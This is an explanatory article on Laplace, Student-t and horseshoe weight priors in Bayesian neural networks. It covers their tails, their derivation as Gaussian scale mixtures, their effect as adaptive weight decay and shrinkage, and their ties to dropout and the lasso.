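# Heavy-tailed weight priors for neural networks: Laplace and Student-t priors in Bayesian deep learning

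## What is a weight prior, and what makes it heavy-tailed?

A weight prior is a probability distribution that the modeller chooses for a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, before looking at any training data. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and it averages its predictions over that distribution. The usual prior is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred at zero. A heavy-tailed prior gives very large weights more probability than a Gaussian with the same variance does. The two standard examples are the Laplace and Student-t distributions.

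Bayesian deep learning took shape in the 1990s, largely through the work of David MacKay and Radford Neal (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2023). Its main attraction is how it handles uncertainty. Ordinary training often produces networks that are accurate but overconfident, assigning higher probabilities to their predictions than their success rate justifies. Averaging over many plausible networks should correct some of this overconfidence. Neal had considered heavy-tailed priors by 1996, but the Gaussian remained the default. Whether replacing it improves predictions depends on the kind of network and on how well one can compute the average.

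### From weights to predictions

A fully connected neural network (FCNN) passes an input $x$ through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to every entry:

$$h^{(\ell)}(x)=\phi\big(w^{(\ell)}\,h^{(\ell-1)}(x)\big),\qquad h^{(0)}(x)=x.$$

Even small networks have many weights. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) used a three-layer fully connected network with 100 units in each hidden layer for experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The images have 784 pixels, so the network has 78,400 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 89,400 weights, not counting the constant offsets called biases. The vector $w$ contains all of these weights.

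The likelihood $p(\mathcal D\mid w)$ is the probability of the observed labels in the training data $\mathcal D$ given weights $w$. Choosing a likelihood means choosing a training loss. In classification, the network outputs a probability for each class, and the negative log-likelihood is the usual cross-entropy loss. In regression with Gaussian noise, it is the squared error, up to constants.

The prior $p(w)$ and the likelihood combine through Bayes' rule into the posterior, the distribution over weights after conditioning on the data:

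$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(w)\;p(\mathcal D\mid w).$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and the constant it leaves out makes the total probability one.

To predict the label $y^*$ of a new input $x^*$, a BNN averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability. In practice one averages over a finite number $S$ of settings $w_1,\dots,w_S$ drawn from the posterior:

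$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y^*\mid x^*,w_s).$$

Suppose half of the sampled networks give a smudged digit a 95% probability of being a 4 and 5% of being a 9, and the other half give the reverse. Each prediction is highly confident, but the average prediction is 50% for each digit, which describes what the data support much better.

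The prior has very little influence in a model with few parameters and a lot of data, because each new example adds a factor to the likelihood while the prior stays the same. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so the data leave many combinations of weights almost undetermined, and the prior still has influence over those combinations. A good prior is also hard to choose, because practitioners care about the functions that the weights produce, and nobody has direct intuitions about individual weights.

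### The Gaussian default and weight decay

The default prior treats every weight as an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The survey *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) supports this choice by pointing out that the weights of conventionally trained networks tend to be small and roughly centred on zero. The rest of the case for it is mostly convenience. Arbel and colleagues find no theoretical evidence that the Gaussian is preferable to other priors, and researchers questioned it further when they noticed that artificially sharpened posteriors often predict better than the correct ones.

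The Gaussian prior also has a close tie to ordinary training. Instead of averaging over the posterior, one can look for its highest point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With the Gaussian prior this takes two lines:

$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)+\log p(w)\big],\qquad \log p(w)=-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j w_j^2+\text{const},$$

$$\text{so}\quad w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\min_w\Big[-\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j w_j^2\Big].$$

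The last expression is the training loss plus a penalty on squared weights. This penalty is called weight decay because, under plain gradient descent, it shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion at each step. Training with weight decay is therefore, in a sense, using a Gaussian prior, and a narrower prior (smaller $\sigma^2$) means stronger decay. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) sets out the general rule that the penalty is the negative log of the prior, so a Laplace prior leads to a penalty on absolute values, the L1 penalty.

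The MAP estimate is a single weight setting, so a prediction from it doesn't average over the posterior. Two priors can lead to similar MAP estimates but quite different posteriors around them.

### Three densities

For a single weight $w$ with mean zero, the three densities are as follows.

$$\text{Gaussian:}\quad p(w)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{w^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(w)=\sigma^2$$

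$$\text{Laplace:}\quad p(w)=\frac{1}{2b}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{|w|}{b}\Big),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(w)=2b^2$$

$$\text{Student-}t\text{:}\quad p(w)=\frac{\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{\nu+1}{2}\big)}{\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{\nu}{2}\big)\sqrt{\nu\pi}\,s}\Big(1+\frac{w^2}{\nu s^2}\Big)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(w)=\frac{\nu s^2}{\nu-2}\ \text{ for }\nu>2$$

Here $b$ and $s$ are scales, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which only makes the total probability one, and $\nu$, the degrees of freedom, sets how heavy the Student-t's tails are. The Student-t is the Cauchy distribution at $\nu=1$ and approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ grows. Both the Laplace and the Student-t can be written as a Gaussian whose variance is random.

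The distributions differ in which moments exist, that is, for which powers $k$ the average of $|w|^k$ is finite. Every moment is finite for the Gaussian and the Laplace, but the Student-t has finite moments only for $k<\nu$. With $\nu=3$ the weight has a finite mean and variance, but the average of $|w|^3$ is infinite. With $\nu$ at 2 or below there is no finite variance, and the Cauchy has no mean at all. Fortuin and colleagues set $\nu=3$ in their experiments because the tails are then rather heavy but the variance still exists.

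A fair comparison between a Student-t prior and a Gaussian prior matches their variances, so that only the shape differs. A Student-t with $s=1$ and $\nu=3$ has variance 3, so comparing it with a Gaussian of variance 1 would change both the width and the shape of the prior.

### What the tails look like at equal variance

We set all three variances to one, which requires $b=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ for the Laplace and $s=1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ for the Student-t with $\nu=3$. The Student-t density is then $\tfrac{2}{\pi}(1+w^2)^{-2}$. The table gives each density's height at zero and the share of weights in various regions, measured in standard deviations.

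| | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density at zero | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Within 0.1 of zero | 8.0% | 13.2% | 12.6% |
| Beyond 3 | 0.27% | 1.44% | 1.38% |
| Beyond 4 | 0.006% | 0.35% | 0.62% |
| Beyond 10 | effectively none | 0.00007% | 0.04% |

In a layer of a million weights, the expected number beyond four standard deviations is about 63 under a Gaussian prior, 3,500 under a Laplace prior and 6,200 under a Student-t prior. Beyond ten standard deviations, the expected number is effectively zero under the Gaussian, less than one under the Laplace and about 420 under the Student-t.

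The first two rows show that both heavy-tailed densities are higher than the Gaussian at zero. They are also higher far from zero, but the Gaussian is the highest of the three between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 standard deviations. So a heavy-tailed prior with the same variance as a Gaussian describes a network in which a few weights are much larger than under the Gaussian, as the name suggests, but most are closer to zero.

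The Laplace and Student-t densities are similar up to about three standard deviations from zero, but they decay differently further out. The Laplace has an exponential tail, so each further standard deviation divides its density by about 4.1. The Student-t has a power-law tail, so far from zero each doubling of $w$ divides its density by about $2^{\nu+1}$, which is 16 for $\nu=3$. The Gaussian density falls faster than either, and by a growing factor, from about 90 between four and five standard deviations to about 13,000 between nine and ten.

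Moving one weight from zero to ten standard deviations divides the prior density by about $5\times10^{21}$ under the Gaussian, by 1.4 million under the Laplace and by 10,201 under the Student-t. For the two values to have equal posterior density, the training data must be more probable under the large weight by the same factor. A large weight that helps fit the data can therefore remain plausible under a Student-t prior when a Gaussian prior would make it extremely unlikely.

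The term "heavy-tailed" has several definitions. Work on Bayesian deep learning, including that of Fortuin and colleagues, usually calls both the Laplace and the Student-t heavy-tailed, meaning that their tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. Probability theory has a stricter convention, under which a heavy tail must fall more slowly than any exponential, and that excludes the Laplace. Some authors reserve the term for power laws. Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, call power-law priors "very heavy-tailed". They also study a family with density proportional to $\exp(-|w|^p/p)$, which is Gaussian at $p=2$ and Laplace at $p=1$. For $p$ below 1, its tails are heavier than the Laplace's but lighter than any power law. The distinction matters because a result that needs power-law tails may fail for the Laplace.

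### Approximating the posterior

The prediction formula integrates over every weight in the network, and no one can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Most practitioners use one of four families of approximation.

- Sampling methods, or Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), take a long random walk through weight space that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, and they average the predictions of the networks along the way.
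- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight (the mean-field version), and searches it for the member closest to the posterior.
- The Laplace approximation starts from the MAP estimate and fits a Gaussian there, with a spread that depends on how sharply the log posterior curves; it shares only a name with the Laplace prior.
- Deep ensembles are several networks that start from different random weights and train independently, with their predictions averaged at the end.

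Sampling is the only one of the four that approaches the true posterior as computing time grows, but it also takes the most computation. A crude approximation can hide the effect of the prior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) includes as a baseline a network trained with ordinary gradient descent and weight decay, which is the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior.

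### Measuring the result

Most comparisons between priors rest on a few measures, all computed on data that the network did not train on.

Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the most probable class is the right one. It ignores how probable that class was.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes this into account. It is the average of $-\log p$ over the test set, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label, and lower is better. A probability of 0.7 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can give an otherwise accurate network a poor score. NLL is a proper scoring rule, so on average no forecast scores better than the true probabilities.

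Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence, the probability of the predicted class, with accuracy. One sorts the $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap over the bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a network is 90% confident on a thousand images and right on 800 of them, the gap for that confidence bin is ten percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is intuitive but a poor guide on its own. Arbel and colleagues note that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies has a perfect ECE of zero. On ten equally common classes, it would be 10% confident and 10% accurate, no better than guessing. Researchers also disagree about whether to rescale a network's probabilities after training, a standard fix for overconfidence that takes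 little compute, before measuring calibration. In one comparison that Arbel and colleagues discuss, a Bayesian neural network based on the Laplace approximation is significantly better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart without rescaling, but only marginally better with it.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether a network is more uncertain on inputs unlike its training data. Fortuin and colleagues, for instance, trained networks on handwritten digits and checked how well uncertainty alone could separate digits from the clothing images in FashionMNIST. A prior can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In their experiments with FCNNs on MNIST, heavy-tailed priors mostly lowered the error and the NLL relative to the Gaussian but worsened calibration.

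## How do Laplace and Student-t priors arise as mixtures of Gaussians?

The standard Gaussian prior gives every weight in a layer the same variance. Suppose instead that each weight has its own variance $\tau$, drawn at random from some distribution on the positive numbers, and that the weight is Gaussian given $\tau$:

$$\tau\sim p(\tau),\qquad w\mid\tau\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau),\qquad p(w)=\int_0^\infty \mathcal N(w;0,\tau)\,p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

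Statisticians call $p(w)$ a Gaussian scale mixture and $p(\tau)$ its mixing distribution. David Andrews and Colin Mallows set out the general theory in *Scale Mixtures of Normal Distributions* (1974). An exponential mixing distribution produces the Laplace prior, and an inverse-gamma one produces the Student-t.

Mixing always makes the tails heavier. Given $\tau$, the average of $w^2$ is $\tau$ and the average of $w^4$ is $3\tau^2$, so the kurtosis of the mixture (its fourth moment over its squared variance, a common measure of tail weight) is

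$$\frac{E[w^4]}{E[w^2]^2}=3\,\frac{E[\tau^2]}{E[\tau]^2}.$$

The kurtosis equals 3, the Gaussian value, only if $\tau$ is constant. It is 6 for an exponential $\tau$ and infinite for the Student-t with $\nu=3$.

### The two derivations

For the Laplace, let $\tau$ be exponential with mean $2b^2$, so that $p(\tau)=\frac{1}{2b^2}e^{-\tau/(2b^2)}$. Substituting $\tau=x^2$ turns the mixture integral into

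$$p(w)=\frac{1}{b^2\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_0^\infty \exp\!\Big(-\frac{w^2}{2x^2}-\frac{x^2}{2b^2}\Big)dx .$$

Completing the square in the exponent separates out the part that depends on $w$ alone:

$$\frac{w^2}{2x^2}+\frac{x^2}{2b^2}=\frac12\Big(\frac{x}{b}-\frac{|w|}{x}\Big)^2+\frac{|w|}{b}.$$

The integral of the squared part equals $b\sqrt{\pi/2}$ whatever the value of $w$. (To see this, average the integral with the copy of itself that comes from replacing $x$ by $b|w|/x$; the result is half of an ordinary Gaussian integral.) What remains is the Laplace density:

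$$p(w)=\frac{1}{b^2\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot b\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-|w|/b}=\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|w|/b}.$$

For the Student-t, let $\tau$ be inverse-gamma with parameters $\nu/2$ and $\nu s^2/2$, which means that $p(\tau)\propto\tau^{-\nu/2-1}e^{-\nu s^2/(2\tau)}$. The two exponentials now combine directly:

$$p(w)\propto\int_0^\infty \tau^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}-1}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\nu s^2+w^2}{2\tau}\Big)d\tau\;\propto\;\big(\nu s^2+w^2\big)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}\;\propto\;\Big(1+\frac{w^2}{\nu s^2}\Big)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}.$$

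The mixing distributions account for the shapes of the two priors. When both priors have unit variance ($b^2=1/2$, or $\nu=3$ with $s^2=1/3$), $\tau$ averages 1 under each, but half of all weights have $\tau$ below 0.69 under the exponential and below 0.42 under the inverse-gamma. These narrow Gaussians produce the peak at zero. The variance $\tau$ exceeds 10 for 0.005% of weights under the exponential and for 0.8% under the inverse-gamma, whose power-law tail gives the Student-t a power-law tail too.

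### Which variance produced a given weight?

Bayes' rule also runs the mixture backwards, from a weight to the variance behind it. Since $p(\tau\mid w)\propto\mathcal N(w;0,\tau)\,p(\tau)$, the two cases are

$$\text{Laplace:}\quad \frac1\tau\,\Big|\,w\sim\text{inverse-Gaussian}\Big(\text{mean }\frac{1}{b|w|},\ \text{shape }\frac{1}{b^2}\Big),$$

$$\text{Student-}t\text{:}\quad \tau\mid w\sim\text{inverse-gamma}\Big(\frac{\nu+1}{2},\ \frac{\nu s^2+w^2}{2}\Big).$$

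The inverse-Gaussian is a distribution on the positive numbers, not the reciprocal of a Gaussian. Both conditionals are easy to sample from, which allowed Park and Casella to build a sampler for linear regression in *The Bayesian Lasso*.

The variance adjusts to an outlier much more under the Student-t prior than under the Laplace. The expected variance given $w$ is $b^2+b|w|$ for the Laplace and $(\nu s^2+w^2)/(\nu-1)$ for the Student-t. For a weight of 10, with both priors scaled to unit variance and $\nu=3$, these are about 7.6 and 50.5. Using the square roots of these values as standard deviations, the weight is 3.6 standard deviations from zero under the Laplace but only 1.4 under the Student-t.

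### Adaptive weight decay

The expected value of $1/\tau$ given $w$ has a direct meaning for training. Differentiating a Gaussian density with respect to $w$ multiplies it by $-w/\tau$. Doing this under the integral sign gives

$$p'(w)=-w\int_0^\infty\frac1\tau\,\mathcal N(w;0,\tau)\,p(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Now divide by $p(w)$. The integrand becomes $\frac1\tau\,p(\tau\mid w)$, and therefore

$$-\frac{d\log p(w)}{dw}=w\;E\Big[\frac1\tau\,\Big|\,w\Big].$$

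The left side is the gradient of the prior's penalty, which for a Gaussian is ordinary weight decay with the fixed coefficient $1/\sigma^2$. Under any scale mixture it is still weight decay, but with a coefficient that depends on the current size of the weight:

$$E\Big[\frac1\tau\,\Big|\,w\Big]=\frac{1}{b|w|}\ \text{(Laplace)},\qquad E\Big[\frac1\tau\,\Big|\,w\Big]=\frac{\nu+1}{\nu s^2+w^2}\ \text{(Student-}t).$$

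The table gives the coefficient at unit variance for a small, a medium and a large weight, with $\nu=3$ for the Student-t. The gradient is the coefficient times the weight.

| Weight | Gaussian coefficient | Laplace coefficient | Student-t coefficient | Gaussian gradient | Laplace gradient | Student-t gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 14.1 | 3.96 | 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
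| 10 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.40 |

The Gaussian gradient grows in proportion to the weight. The Laplace gradient has the same size everywhere, because its coefficient is inversely proportional to the size of the weight. The Student-t gradient peaks at $|w|=\sqrt\nu\,s$, here 1, and then falls towards zero, so the prior hardly affects a weight that the data have made large.

Polson and Scott (2011), in *Data augmentation for non-Gaussian regression models using variance-mean mixtures*, proved a more general version of the identity, which also covers mixtures where the mean shifts with the variance. They used it to find MAP estimates by alternating two steps: compute the expected $1/\tau$ for each weight, then solve a least-squares problem with those values as penalties. Under a Laplace prior, the expected $1/\tau$ goes to infinity as a weight approaches zero, so they delete such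 weights from the model and occasionally test whether one should return. When the penalty is not convex, as with the Student-t, the procedure may stop at a local optimum, but this matters less for neural networks, whose training loss is already non-convex.

In *Fast Compute for ML Optimization*, Polson and Sokolov (2026) replace the single fixed decay rate that AdamW, a widely used optimiser, applies to all parameters with the per-parameter rate that the prior implies. Their experiments are on synthetic logistic regression with at most 500 coefficients. Each step solves a linear system, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of coefficients, so the algorithm isn't a practical way to train a large network. The identity depends only on the prior, however, so it holds for each weight of a network of any size.

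### Other mixing distributions

$\tau$ can also follow distributions other than the exponential and the inverse-gamma. Mike West showed in 1987 that the exponential power family also consists of scale mixtures of Gaussians, with mixing distributions closely related to the stable distributions. Polson and Scott (2010), in *Local Shrinkage Rules, Lévy Processes, and Regularized Regression*, gave a short proof for densities proportional to $\exp(-c|w|^p)$ with $0 < p \le 2$, and listed several other members of the class, including priors with a gamma or an inverse-Gaussian variance. If $\tau$ is either zero or a fixed constant, the result is the spike-and-slab prior, under which some weights are exactly zero and the rest are Gaussian.

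The horseshoe prior is probably the best known of the newer members. It belongs to the global-local priors, which split the variance of weight $j$ into a global scale $g$, shared by a whole layer, and a local scale $\lambda_j$ of the weight's own:

$$w_j\mid\lambda_j,g\sim\mathcal N(0,\,g^2\lambda_j^2),\qquad p(\lambda_j)=\frac{2}{\pi(1+\lambda_j^2)}\ \text{ for }\lambda_j>0.$$

$\lambda_j$ has a half-Cauchy distribution, the positive half of a Cauchy. In *The horseshoe estimator for sparse signals*, Carvalho, Polson and Scott (2010) also put a half-Cauchy on the global scale. The resulting density of $w$ has no closed form, but they proved that it is infinite at zero and that its tails fall like $1/w^2$, as the Cauchy's do.

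Both properties are visible in the mixing density, which for $g=1$ is proportional to $\tau^{-1/2}(1+\tau)^{-1}$. Large values of $\tau$ determine the tails of the prior, and there the density falls like $\tau^{-3/2}$, the same rate as the inverse-gamma at $\nu=1$. Small values determine the shape of the peak. The horseshoe's mixing density is infinite at $\tau=0$, so the prior has an infinite spike. The exponential density is finite there, so the Laplace has a sharp corner of finite height. The inverse-gamma density falls to zero, so the Student-t has a smooth, rounded peak.

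### The shrinkage factor

A convenient scale for comparing these priors is the shrinkage factor $\kappa$. Suppose the data supply one noisy measurement $y$ of a weight, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Given $\tau$, the posterior mean is

$$E[w\mid y,\tau]=\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,y=(1-\kappa)\,y,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{1+\tau}.$$

The estimate is close to zero when $\kappa$ is near 1 and close to the measurement $y$ when $\kappa$ is near 0. If $\tau$ is random, so is $\kappa$, and averaging over its posterior gives $E[w\mid y]=(1-E[\kappa\mid y])\,y$. We don't measure a network's weights directly, but if the log-likelihood is roughly quadratic in one weight, with curvature $h$ and the other weights held fixed, the same algebra gives $\kappa=1/(1+h\tau)$.

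Each mixing distribution implies a prior distribution for $\kappa$. For the horseshoe with $g=1$, this is Beta(1/2, 1/2), whose U-shaped density gave the horseshoe its name. The table lists the probability each prior gives to weak, intermediate and strong shrinkage, and the estimate it produces from a measurement of $y=10$.

| Prior | κ below 0.1 | κ from 0.1 to 0.9 | κ above 0.9 | Posterior mean for y = 10 |
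|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Laplace, variance 1 | 0.01% | 89.5% | 10.5% | 8.6 |
| Student-t, ν = 3, variance 1 | 1.0% | 96.1% | 2.9% | 9.6 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 26.1% | 73.6% | 0.3% | 9.8 |
| Horseshoe, g = 1 | 20.5% | 59.0% | 20.5% | 9.8 |

The Laplace prior is better than the Student-t at suppressing noise and worse at preserving signals. For large $y$, its posterior mean falls short of the measurement by a constant $1/b$. Carvalho and colleagues note that a smaller $b$ therefore removes more noise but increases the shortfall on real signals. The Student-t avoids the shortfall but gives little probability to near-total shrinkage, particularly at small $\nu$. Of these priors, only the horseshoe gives substantial probability to both near-total shrinkage and almost no shrinkage.

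How much this matters in practice depends on the problem. Polson and Scott simulated 100 datasets from a probit regression (a model for yes-or-no outcomes) with 25 coefficients, five equal to $\sqrt5$ and the rest zero. The median squared error was 0.7 for the horseshoe's posterior mean and 12.3 for a lasso with its penalty chosen by cross-validation. The test favours the horseshoe because the true coefficients were a few large values among exact zeros. It also compares a posterior mean with a posterior mode, so the prior may not account for all of the difference.

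### Scales shared by a whole unit

So far every weight has had its own $\tau$. In a network, it is natural for all the weights that enter or leave a unit to share one $\tau$. The weights are then independent given $\tau$, but not once $\tau$ is averaged out. They remain uncorrelated because each has mean zero given $\tau$, but their squares are positively correlated, with $\operatorname{Cov}(w_1^2,w_2^2)=\operatorname{Var}(\tau)$ for any two weights in the group.

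With an inverse-gamma $\tau$ shared by $n$ weights, the integral from the Student-t derivation gives

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n)\propto\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{\nu s^2}\Big)^{-\frac{\nu+n}{2}},\qquad E\Big[\frac1\tau\,\Big|\,w_1,\dots,w_n\Big]=\frac{\nu+n}{\nu s^2+\|w\|^2},$$

where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Each weight on its own still has a Student-t distribution. The decay coefficient, however, now depends on the whole group. Take a weight of 0.1 in a unit with 100 incoming weights, $\nu=3$ and $\nu s^2=1$. If the other 99 weights are also 0.1, the coefficient is 51.5. If they are all 1, it is 1.03. With separate scales it would be 3.96 in both cases. Training therefore drives a uniformly weak unit towards zero as a block, while a small weight in a strong unit is left more or less alone.

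Ghosh and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors*, used this to infer from the data how many units a layer needs. All weights into a unit share one half-Cauchy scale, and a second half-Cauchy scale covers the layer. When a unit's scale is close to zero, all its incoming weights are close to zero and the unit is effectively switched off. This almost never happens when each weight has its own independent scale. With $g=1$ and 100 incoming weights, the prior probability that all 100 lie within 0.1 of zero is below $10^{-70}$ with separate horseshoe scales, compared with roughly 2% with one shared scale.

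The horseshoe's tails can also be a drawback, because a unit that avoids shrinkage has almost no regularisation at all. Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors*, observed that with little training data the resulting large weights can hurt generalisation. They adopted a regularised horseshoe, which replaces the unit's variance $g^2\lambda^2$ by

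$$\frac{c^2\,g^2\lambda^2}{c^2+g^2\lambda^2}.$$

This is close to $g^2\lambda^2$ when $g^2\lambda^2$ is small and never exceeds $c^2$, so the largest weights have an ordinary Gaussian prior with variance $c^2$. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) also divides each unit's variance among its weights, so more variance for one weight leaves less for the others.

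### Automatic relevance determination and dropout

In the 1990s, before the horseshoe, MacKay and Neal developed automatic relevance determination, in which all the weights leaving a unit share a scale. Applied to the input layer, it selects features, because an input whose scale shrinks to nearly zero no longer affects the prediction. Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*, write such priors as Gaussian scale mixtures and leave the mixing distribution open. An inverse-gamma distribution on the variance, a common choice, gives the grouped Student-t prior above, now on outgoing weights. A scale that is either zero or one gives a spike-and-slab prior on whole features. The number of active features then follows a binomial distribution, which is rather rigid, so Cui and colleagues replace it with a distribution that an expert can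 specify directly.

Attaching a scale to outgoing weights is the same as multiplying the unit's output by a random number. Write the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ as $w_{ij}=g\lambda_i\beta_{ij}$, with $\beta_{ij}$ standard Gaussian, and let $h_i$ be the output of unit $i$. The total input to unit $j$ is

$$\sum_i w_{ij}h_i=g\sum_i\beta_{ij}\,(\lambda_i h_i).$$

One can treat $\lambda_i$ as part of the weights, which gives a scale mixture prior, or as noise on the activation $h_i$. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen unit outputs to zero during training, is the case where $\lambda_i$ is either zero or a constant, so the matching prior is a spike-and-slab shared by all of a unit's outgoing weights. Eric Nalisnick, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Padhraic Smyth derived this correspondence for multiplicative noise in general in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2019).

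The correspondence concerns the prior and doesn't make dropout training a way to compute the posterior. Dropout draws new noise for every training example and fits a single set of $\beta_{ij}$, whereas each unit in a BNN has one unknown $\lambda_i$, whose value the training data gradually narrow down. Other work does treat a Gaussian version of dropout as variational inference, with a prior density proportional to $1/|w|$. That prior is also a scale mixture, with $p(\tau)\propto1/\tau$, but neither density has a finite integral. Arnstad and colleagues cite earlier findings that the improper prior causes irreparable defects in the posterior.

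## How is the Laplace prior related to the lasso?

The lasso fits linear regressions, and its solution is the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior on the coefficients. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced it as a compromise between two older techniques. Subset selection drops some predictors entirely, which gives models that are easy to interpret, but a small change in the data can change which ones it keeps. Ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay, is stable but never sets a coefficient to zero. The lasso minimises the squared error while capping the sum of the absolute coefficients, which shrinks the coefficients and sets some to exactly zero.

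A cap on that sum has the same effect as a penalty proportional to it. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and an independent Laplace prior on every coefficient, the MAP estimate is

$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\min_w\Big[\frac{1}{2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\sum_i\big(y_i-x_i^\top w\big)^2+\frac1b\sum_j|w_j|\Big].$$

Multiplying through by $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ gives the lasso with penalty strength $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2/b$. Park and Casella credit Tibshirani himself with this Bayesian reading.

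### Soft thresholding

The simplest case has one weight and one measurement $y$ of it, with noise of variance 1. The function to minimise is $\tfrac12(y-w)^2+|w|/b$. For positive $w$ its slope is $w-y+1/b$, which vanishes at $w=y-1/b$, and this point is positive only if $y>1/b$. Negative $w$ gives the mirror image. When $|y|\le 1/b$, the function rises in both directions away from zero, so the minimum is at zero itself. Putting the cases together,

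$$\hat w=\operatorname{sign}(y)\,\max\big(|y|-1/b,\;0\big).$$

This rule, called soft thresholding, moves every measurement towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. Tibshirani derived the same formula for regressions whose predictors are orthonormal (mutually uncorrelated and equally scaled), where it applies to each least-squares coefficient separately.

His prostate cancer example shows roughly this pattern even though the predictors are correlated. The least-squares coefficients for cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles were 0.69, 0.23 and 0.32. The lasso reduced each by 0.13 to 0.16, to 0.56, 0.10 and 0.16. It set the other five coefficients, which were at most 0.16 in absolute value under least squares, to zero.

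### The estimate and the posterior

Take a measurement of $y=0.8$ and a prior with $b=1$. The threshold is 1, so the MAP estimate is exactly 0. The posterior mean is about 0.39. There is a short way to see why the two differ. The posterior density vanishes at both ends of the line, so its derivative integrates to zero, which means that the slope of the log posterior, $y-w-\operatorname{sign}(w)/b$, averages to zero under the posterior. Rearranging,

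$$E[w\mid y]=y-\frac1b\Big[P(w>0\mid y)-P(w<0\mid y)\Big].$$

Here the posterior gives 70.3% probability to positive weights and 29.7% to negative ones, so the mean is $0.8-0.405\approx0.39$. The MAP estimate moves $y$ toward zero by $1/b$, stopping at zero, while the mean moves it by $1/b$ times the difference between the two probabilities. When nearly all the probability is on one sign, the two estimates are almost equal, and at $y=5$ both are 4.00. The mean is exactly zero only when $y=0$.

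Samples from the posterior are never exactly zero. The Laplace density has a sharp peak at zero, but its height there is finite, so the prior gives the single value zero no probability, and multiplying by a likelihood doesn't change that. In the example, 12% of posterior samples lie within 0.1 of zero and 0.13% within 0.001. The sharp peak does put the posterior's maximum at exactly zero for a range of measurements, but only a method that maximizes the posterior will return that zero. So a BNN with a Laplace prior averages over networks whose weights are all nonzero, not over sparse networks.

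*A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) also concludes that, in regression, the fully Bayesian lasso selects no variables and isn't a sparse model. It adds that a Bayesian would more naturally report the posterior mean or median than the mode. A prior produces exact zeros in its samples only if it puts positive probability at exactly zero, as the spike-and-slab does.

### The Bayesian lasso

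Park and Casella's Bayesian lasso keeps the Laplace prior and uses its mixture form to sample the whole posterior. Their main technical change was to make the prior's scale proportional to the noise standard deviation, which guarantees that the posterior has a single peak. With a fixed scale and unknown noise, it can have two. In their example, a single coefficient estimated from ten observations has one peak near the least-squares value of 5, where the noise variance is small, and another at zero, where the noise variance is large.

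The whole posterior also shows how uncertain an estimate of zero is, which the lasso handles badly. Tibshirani's approximate formula gives a standard error of 0 to every coefficient the lasso removes, while the Bayesian lasso gives each one a credible interval.

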